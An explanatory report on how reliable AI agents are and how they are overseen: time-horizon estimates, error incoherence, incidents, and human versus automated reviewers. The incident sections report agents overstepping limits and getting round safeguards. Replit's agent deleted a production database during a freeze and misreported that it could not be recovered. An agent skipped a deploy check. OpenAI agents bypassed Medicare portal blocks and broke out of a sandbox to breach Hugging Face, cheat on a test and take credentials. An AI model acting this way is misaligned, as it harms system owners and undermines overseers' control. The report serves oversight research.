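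The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a way to estimate them. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time, however far it has already got. This is a constant hazard rate, as in radioactive decay, and it makes the 50% horizon a half-life. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task,

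chance of success = (1/2)^(t / T₅₀)

This is the same calculation as for a task of n steps, with each minute of human work counted as a step. To find the horizon for some other success rate q, set the left-hand side to q and solve for t:

t = T₅₀ × ln q / ln 0.5

For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, this gives:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
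| 80% | 0.32 | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 46 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 26 seconds |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the tasks a model can complete by a factor of about ten. When the 50% horizon doubles, the others double too. At the rate Kwa and colleagues first reported, one doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At one doubling every four months, which is closer to recent estimates, the delay would be about two years.

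The model can be tested on the 80% horizon, which METR does estimate. The match was reasonable for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model when Ord was writing. It is worse for GPT-5 (using horizons from METR's report, as posted by a forum user; tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*) and much worse for METR's original estimate of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant |
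|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 | 1 hour 33 minutes |

From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time more than doubled, but the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time grew by two minutes. Someone who read only the 50% figure would have greatly overestimated how much longer Opus 4.5 could safely work alone.

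Estimates for individual models are too noisy to rely heavily on any one of them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. All three 80% horizons in the table fall within that range. If a model's success rate barely changes across it, the exact task length at which the rate drops below 80% is hard to locate.

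### Does the risk change during a task?

By February 2026 Ord had dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Its shape parameter, k, is 1 when the hazard is constant and below 1 when the hazard falls as the task proceeds. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and differed little between newer and older models.

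For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard means that more of the failures happen on short tasks. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon of Opus 4.5 drops from about four minutes to about 15 seconds. Ord concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain", because METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

The apparent fall in hazard may not be real. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that even a perfectly measured horizon curve of this kind cannot show whether the risk falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It would complete about 2% of one-hour tasks of the first kind and 93% of the second. As tasks get longer, its average success rate falls steeply at first and then slowly, as it would if the risk per minute were declining,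 even though the risk is constant within each task.

Repeated runs help separate the two explanations. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, two runs of the same task tend to end the same way. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of a model's runs at a given METR task had the same outcome 83% of the time, against about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao applies this idea to METR's data and finds that the results for five leading models in the original release are inconsistent with a risk of failure that stays level or falls during a task. The risk might rise as a task goes on, or human working time might be only a loose guide to how hard a task is for an AI. The conclusion rests on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in METR's later release it depends on how METR obtained the human times.

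For supervision, the agreement between runs seems more important than the shape of the hazard. It means that failures are largely concentrated in particular tasks, as with the steady agent in the earlier example, so they are predictable in principle. A company that gives its agent the same kinds of job every week can learn from past runs which kinds tend to fail. Failure on an unfamiliar job is harder to predict, because job length is only a rough guide and the agent's own confidence is often a worse one.

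METR has since had to extend its measurements. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. By May it regarded any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, because it had too few tasks that long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), capabilities were still growing exponentially on some measures, but models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

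A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, is hard to use for deciding what to leave unchecked. Models do best on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, and those are also the tasks where a bad result is easiest to catch without a person. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is much messier than the benchmarks, and that at an 80% success rate, the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle inside the company grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, which would put their 50% horizon on real work at a few hours at most. The comparison with benchmark results is rough, because OpenAI's estimate counts a task that needed a little human help as a failure,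 while the benchmark tasks allow no help at all.

### Are the remaining errors more erratic?

Some failures recur because a model has a fixed wrong idea about a task, and testers can hope to find and correct those. Others are close to random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between them by giving models the same question, usually at least 30 times, and splitting the error into two parts:

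error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all attempts, and variance is the error from scatter between attempts. Error-incoherence, their measure of erratic failure, is variance divided by total error. A model that makes exactly the same mistake every time scores 0, and a model whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on exam questions and safety questions, and some of these models on software repairs. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more erratic its errors were. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the *same* question, splitting them at the median length. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were much more erratic. Length itself may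 be responsible, or a model may take longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. The remaining errors became less erratic on easy questions but more erratic on the hardest, although the researchers describe the latter trend as noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing the size of these models reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

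Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that is erratic, so it can rise while a model improves. If total error falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and variance, the erratic part, falls from 0.16 to 0.12, both kinds of error have shrunk, but the erratic share has grown from 40% to 60%. The larger model is still the better one to use, but its remaining failures are harder to anticipate from its past ones. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest Qwen3 model in the comparison had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the trend may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

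The finding is compatible with the agreement between runs in METR's data, because an agent can be dependable on most of its work and still be erratic on the hard tasks. METR's runs include easy tasks that a model always completes and hard ones that it never does, whereas Hägele and colleagues looked at the make-up of the errors.

Erratic errors are less likely than systematic ones to strike every copy of a model at once, and they are easier to average away. When Hägele and colleagues combined several answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for an action such as deleting a shared branch. An agent could instead propose the command ten times and stop if the proposals disagreed, which would catch some erratic errors before they took effect but miss any mistake the model makes every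 time.

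## What has happened when agents changed real systems unchecked?

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and better models should help with some of them more than others.

The agent may misjudge how much its action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared database for a private test copy. This should become rarer as models improve, because a better model is more likely to notice or look for signs that other people use the database. Even a better model will still make this mistake if there are no signs to find.

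An attacker can hide instructions in a file or web page, and an agent that reads them may do what the attacker wants instead of what the user asked. A better model may recognise more of these attacks, but attackers can adapt them to the new model, so the failure rate depends on the attackers' efforts as well as the developer's.

An overeager agent may exceed the scope of its task. Greater capability could make this less or more likely, because a better model may judge better what the user would allow but can also get around obstacles that would have stopped a weaker one.

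Finally, a misaligned agent may pursue a goal of its own. Capability helps an agent pursue any goal, so there is little reason to expect more capable models to do this less. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, although it tests every model for it. Its examples from internal testing were of overeagerness and honest mistakes.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent on a project under a "code and action freeze", a ban on any change to the live system. He had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it, SFist (2025) reported. The agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

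Lemkin had forbidden the deletion and asked for human verification, but only through instructions to the agent, and nothing in the software seems to have enforced them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development should never have been able to delete production data. NDTV quotes his announcement that Replit had started to separate development and production databases automatically, which it did only after the loss.

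A more capable model would probably have helped, since the most accurate agents in the Princeton tests rarely broke explicit rules. Still, a company that runs thousands of tasks would be unwise to rely on an instruction alone to protect its live data.

A person would very likely have caught this mistake too. If the software had paused and shown Lemkin a command to delete the live database during a freeze, he would easily have recognised the problem.

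The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but according to Vanlightly, who writes about software engineering, Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered it. This matters for any scheme in which an agent asks for approval only before actions it judges irreversible, because this agent was wrong about what could be undone. Its explanation that it had "panicked" is also weak evidence of why it deleted the data, because a model writes such explanations after the event and they may not describe the actual cause.

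Days later, as Vanlightly also relates, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI deleted the files of a user who was just trying it out.

Anthropic's internal incident log contains similar cases. One agent attempted to change a production database by running migrations, which usually alter how a database is organised. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to deploy software, failed an automatic check, and ran the command again with an option that skipped the check. Unlike Lemkin's freeze, this check was part of the software, but the agent could turn it off.

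### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website during an internal test in which it had to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June, it got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. It also read parts of the internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way to get back in.

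OpenAI reported only one lasting change to the server, the test file. Australia objected mainly to what the agent had read, so a rule that required approval only for actions that change a system might have missed most of what Australia objected to.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the Medicare web portal had repeatedly blocked OpenAI's agent, which "found a way around those blocks", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had not been authorised to use government websites in this way. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and no person was approving its steps.

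It is hard to see how greater capability would have prevented this. A weaker agent would have met the same refusals and been more likely to report that it couldn't get the data. The break-in required some skill, but not exceptional skill. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the Australian breaches "not super sophisticated" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). A better model might have accepted the refusals, but that would be an improvement in how well it stays within its authority, which it could have without being any better at research.

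Anyone watching the agent could have seen the refusals and stopped it. OpenAI found the incident only when it went back through "billions" of training and test runs, too many for people to have read as they happened. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened.

The number of runs does not explain the rest of the delay. OpenAI waited until 10 September to notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and did so by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent it. The government's own systems had not detected the break-in either, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

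An audit this late could lead to repairs but could not undo the agent's access to the information it had read. That information was not very sensitive, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor". OpenAI has since added alarms that go off during tests if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Kwon credited these alarms when OpenAI told the state government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. Closer monitoring of the agents cut the delay from months to two days without requiring a better model.

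### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI reviewed its old runs because of a more serious incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. They were supposed to attack software, but only inside an isolated environment. They escaped it and left messages for one another on an internal OpenAI service, although they should have been working separately. Some then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

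The losses were much larger than in Australia. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own research systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. In a separate test, another model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access.

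The agents were not authorised to do this, and their recorded reasoning shows that some of them recognised it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because its instructions did not cover attacks on outside companies. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

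Three of Anthropic's four causes seem to have contributed to some extent. The agents were overeager in pursuing a good result and mistaken about how to get one. Most already had the correct answer to their task, but they had read public documents suggesting that the grader would check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so days of intrusion did not raise their scores. The "GO" message worked much like a planted instruction, although it came from another of OpenAI's agents, not an attacker.

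The agents did serious damage, but it is harder to say whether they had a goal of their own. Some stopped working on their tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group, behaviour that OpenAI calls misaligned. However, OpenAI also traces the break-in to attempts to cheat on the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

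The incident also does not suggest that greater capability would have kept the agents within their limits. An internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly capable did most of the damage, and OpenAI says that its models' methods of cheating have become more complex as the models have improved. Training may have made this worse. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for hidden files and weaknesses, and some earned rewards by doing so.

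A model that could solve the ExploitGym tasks honestly would have had less reason to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. But some of the tasks may have no solution, and developers tend to replace a test once models can pass it, so there will usually be tasks that the latest model can't do.

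OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, though it is presumably just as capable in both conditions. This is reassuring about ordinary products, but not about the same model in other settings.

### Could people have stopped it?

People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene at Hugging Face, three of them before the agents got in on 11 July.

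| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | An outage caused by the agents' activity on an internal service | Security staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume |
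| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, who analysed the company's report. That ended the break-in almost a week before the agents' owner knew about it.

So a lack of human supervision only partly explains what happened. The people on duty on 27 June had an alert and the authority to stop the test, but they apparently did not understand how serious the activity was. OpenAI admits that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response, though it says this in hindsight. The decision would look more reasonable if staff had been getting many similar false alarms, but OpenAI does not say in its summary whether they had.

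OpenAI also says that its automated monitoring, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It may well have, but there had already been an alert two weeks earlier, and the response to a second one would have depended on the same kind of human judgement. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

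Another kind of check would have been for a person to approve every action. The daily totals in Hugging Face's report add up to 17,613 actions, by Dubach's count. At thirty seconds each, reviewing them would have taken one person about 147 hours, which is longer than the campaign lasted. But a single refusal when an agent first tried to reach the internet might have stopped that agent, leaving fewer actions to review, though other agents could still have tried.

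The damage was only partly reversible. A company can replace stolen credentials and rebuild its servers, but the agents had also copied private code, and some had put private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Hugging Face could delete that dataset but might not know whether anyone had already copied it.

The human check worked in some less dramatic cases. Anthropic has collected 52 overeager actions by Claude Code from real sessions in which an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. In the denied cases, an employee read a dangerous proposal and rejected it, and no harm followed. The employee had favourable conditions for review, looking at one action at a time and presumably having set the task, and so was in a good position to know what the task called for. Anthropic doesn't say how many actions employees caught in time or how many they approved by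 mistake.

### What a handful of cases cannot show

Other developers have had similar incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, and that Google's Gemini broke into several systems by guessing login details. Capable agents from several companies have therefore exceeded their authority on real systems, but we don't know how often this happens because nobody has counted the actions that went well.

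Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's review had covered one billion runs and found 1,000 serious incidents. The failure rate would be one in a million, which most people would consider excellent, but there would still be 1,000 victims. If the review had found ten incidents, the rate would be one in a hundred million, but news reports about Medicare and Hugging Face would look much the same.

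Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. In most runs, the agent probably never meets a refusal it could get around, so those runs are no evidence of what it would do if it met one. The relevant failure rate for the Medicare case is how often agents broke in after a website refused them, which could be high even if breaches were very rare among all runs.

The number of incidents is also uncertain. In October, OpenAI was still reviewing tests from as far back as November 2025. Marles said in September that the agents' contact with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal". One of these sites belonged to the crime statistics office of New South Wales. The state's premier, Chris Minns, has since said an OpenAI agent got into a research database there, although he may have been describing a separate incident. Anthropic told the parliamentary hearing that it had reviewed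 hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites.

Published cases are also a biased sample. A break-in at a government agency makes the news, but a slightly wrong figure in a spreadsheet may never be noticed. Successful human checks are rarely reported either, because no incident occurs when an employee rejects a bad command. The known cases may therefore overrepresent serious harm and underrepresent small mistakes and successful human checks.

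For the same reason, the rise in serious reports from 2025 to 2026 does not show that agents have become more dangerous per action. People were using many more of them, and developers had begun to search their old records. Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator and require companies to report such incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). Mandatory reporting should increase the number of known cases even if agents behave as before. To calculate a failure rate, somebody would also have to record how many actions the agents took and how many of those gave them an opportunity to do the same kind of harm.

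## Who catches the remaining errors better, a person or a second model?

An agent's error causes a loss only if nothing stops it. The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops before they take effect. If an agent takes N actions and gets a share p of them wrong,

wrong actions that take effect = N × p × (1 − d)

Suppose an agent gets 20 of its 1,000 daily actions wrong and its user catches 16 of them, so four take effect. The next model gets only five wrong, but by now the user barely reads its proposals and catches just one, so four still take effect.

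The user could use an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer one with their coding agents. To choose between a person and a model, the user needs to estimate d for each. Using both makes sense only if they miss different errors.

### Why people are bad at checking good systems

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, doubted that human operators could watch for trouble in industrial plants run by computers, partly because of the limits of attention. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A classic way to keep operators alert was to make them write down the readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

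Bainbridge also doubted that operators would know enough. Plants install computers because they can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so operators cannot check each decision in real time. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to evaluate them either. Operators also get out of practice. Those who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who steps in only during an emergency has no time to do this. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

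Some of this applies to agents better than the rest. A person who approves commands has something to do at every prompt, so the half-hour limit may not apply. An agent, unlike a chemical reaction, will also wait for an answer. And checking can be much easier than doing, since a user who couldn't have written the software can still see that a command deletes a database. But a user who has ignored the agent for two hours and then gets a prompt is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator in an emergency.

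Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, measured how well people monitor an automated system while doing something else. They gave 24 adults a flight simulation with three tasks. The subjects kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The researchers warned the subjects that the software would miss some, which they would have to catch themselves.

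For half the subjects, the software was equally reliable in every block, catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some of them and nine for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. The people with the alternating software were soon catching over 80% of what it missed, but those with the steady software went on missing far more. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the software's monitoring. The steady-software group then improved, but still did worse than the alternating group.

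In this experiment, software whose reliability never changed made people inattentive. The experiment did not find that more reliable automation makes people more complacent, although people often cite it as evidence of this. Among the subjects whose software was equally reliable throughout, those whose software caught 14 malfunctions did not differ significantly from those whose software caught nine. With about six people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. They suggested that complacency could also matter when automation is at least 99% reliable, but they did not test this.

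Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in 1993 that the difference appeared after about 20 minutes and vanished when watching the gauges was the subjects' only task. Subjects then caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software performed consistently. But people use agents largely so that they can do something else. Consistency also makes an agent's failures easier to predict, but it seems to have stopped these subjects from looking for them.

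### Rare errors are easy to miss

Research on visual search gives better evidence that a low failure rate itself harms checking. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people become "disturbingly inaccurate" when targets are rare. A later paper, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners.

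The effect can be very large when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If an agent makes one serious error in 1,000 actions, its user is looking for something as rare as the items in the second group.

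Researchers have had little success in fixing this. According to *Individual differences*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped, in which they mixed in short bursts where targets were common and told people whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. If the same applies to agents, a compulsory pause before the "approve" button or a second human signature may help less than expected. However, some misses in these experiments are slips by people who respond too quickly and notice a moment later, and an agent's user could correct those if the action were easy to cancel.

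Searching an image is different from reading a command, but the visual research at least explains why someone might check less carefully without being lazy or foolish. The players seem to have adjusted their effort to how often each item turned up, which is sensible if all errors are equally bad but a mistake when the rarest errors are also the worst.

A pooled analysis of 18 experiments found that the more of a job was automated, the better people performed while the system worked (a correlation of 0.51) and the worse they performed when it failed and they had to take over (−0.34). The harm was most likely when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, as AI agents do. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using experiments like these to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. The experiments also measured how well people took over a task,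 which is harder than refusing a bad command.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) directly compares people with auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and the testers knew only that they were in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or rejected its actions. The experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded what the tester did. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The experimenters then gave the same commands to auto mode.

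The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them caught, which is enough to work out how many both caught and how many both missed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

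Human reviewers like these would have let through 910 dangerous commands on their own. Auto mode alone would have let through 116, and the two together would have let through 110. Adding the reviewers to auto mode would therefore have caught six more dangerous commands out of 1,053.

The testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people as well. If the two kinds of reviewer had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the missed commands, or about 16. Multiplying the two miss rates to estimate the safety of both checks together assumes this independence, so it predicts that 100 commands would get past both, when 110 did. The gap would be much wider for two good reviewers that tend to miss the same commands.

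The experiment can't show exactly what would happen if a person and a model worked together, because neither had access to the other's decisions. A person might check a command even less carefully if a model had already approved it.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with habituation, but some of it could have another cause, because people who click quickly get through more prompts and Anthropic does not say that it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

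The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% makes little difference to the outcome. It raises the share of dangerous commands that get through from 83% to 95%, and a model that proposed 13% fewer of them would offset that. Habituation does much more damage when the reviewer was good to begin with. If a reviewer who catches 80% of errors slips to 40%, three times as many get through.

### How far to trust that result

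Anthropic ran the comparison and sells the product that won. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the reviewer is better than constantly asking people for approval, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He points out that the reviewer still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

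The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. Knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful, but a developer whose own database was at stake would probably have read the prompts more closely. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because even at four times the testers' catch rate, developers would catch only 54% of the commands.

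A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every error. Anthropic does not give auto mode's false alarm rate for this experiment, but in an earlier test on its employees' ordinary work, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of actions.

A more serious limitation is that the commands were clearly dangerous, which gives an advantage to a model that reads every prompt with the same care. Catching scope errors requires knowing what the user meant. For example, whether an agent should delete an old remote branch depends on the user's intent, which the user knows better than anyone. The testers did not have this advantage, because the experimenters had swapped in a command unrelated to what the testers wanted. The experiment therefore shows that auto mode is much better than a typical distracted person at spotting obvious danger, but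 it is much weaker evidence about who is better at spotting a sensible-looking action that the user did not want.

### Approval rates in real use

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because the right rate depends on how many requests are harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many people click through them by reflex. They may, but if 97% of the prompts are harmless, approving 97% could be exactly right. If only one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and these users are rejecting too many. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of what it reviews, which isn't evidence of carelessness either.

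Comparing permission prompts with plans is more informative. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. This suggests that users read them, but many probably wanted a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. A plan comes up once and is about what the user wants, while a permission prompt may be the fortieth that afternoon and contain a line of code that the user only half understands.

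Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed every command that began with "python". For these people, the alternative to an automated reviewer is often, in practice, no review.

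Anthropic has also compared the two kinds of review on real work. It had a model rate the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, on a scale from 0 to 10, and judge how explicitly the user had asked for it. A rating of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode.

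The flagged sessions may not be a fair sample, which would weaken this evidence. Suppose manual review and auto mode each let through 24 serious cases in the same total number of sessions, but the safety systems flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they also picked up attempts that auto mode had blocked. The rates of serious cases among flagged sessions would then be 6.3% for manual review and 2.4% for auto mode, even though neither method was safer. The people who chose auto mode may also have differed from those who did not in skill or in the work they gave the agent.

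### Do reviewers get careless with agents' code?

People also review agents' work after it is finished. On GitHub, an agent can submit a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that somebody reviews before it goes in. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

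When the researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. When they divided the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience at the time, approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results better than a justified increase in trust. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code just as thoroughly. However, they measured thoroughness by the number of comments rather than time spent inspecting, and a reviewer who inspects better code just as thoroughly will find less to comment on. They did not measure code quality directly, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational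 if the code had improved.

The paper has two better arguments. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents could still have improved. The second argument is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval and the calendar date did not, whereas an improvement in the agents should show up in the date. However, any one reviewer's experience always increases with the date, so the two effects can't be separated cleanly enough to make this persuasive.

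A follow-up on the same data weakens the case for habituation a little. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) confirmed the rise in approval and looked for signs that the comments had become less informative. Its four measures included how varied the vocabulary was, how often comments referred to particular pieces of code and how often they asked for something specific. None of the four clearly declined. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments they wrote were about as long and specific as before. They were presumably still reading properly, at least in the reviews where they commented.

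So the reviewers became more willing to approve agents' code, and nobody knows whether they were right to. Even at the end, well under half of their reviews were approvals. Some of the others were comments that neither approved nor rejected the change, but this is still very different from accepting 97% of permission prompts. "Human review" covers both activities, and how well people check an agent clearly depends on what they are checking.

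### How the automated reviewers decide

Claude Code's auto mode lets searches, file reads and edits inside the project run without review, and sends every other action to a reviewing model that works in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reconsiders it with written reasoning and either blocks it or lets it through.

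The second stage is meant to remove false alarms. When Anthropic tested the system in March 2026 on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, the first stage flagged 8.5% of them and the full system blocked only 0.4%. But the second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first had caught. On 52 real overeager actions that Anthropic had collected, the share missed rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both.

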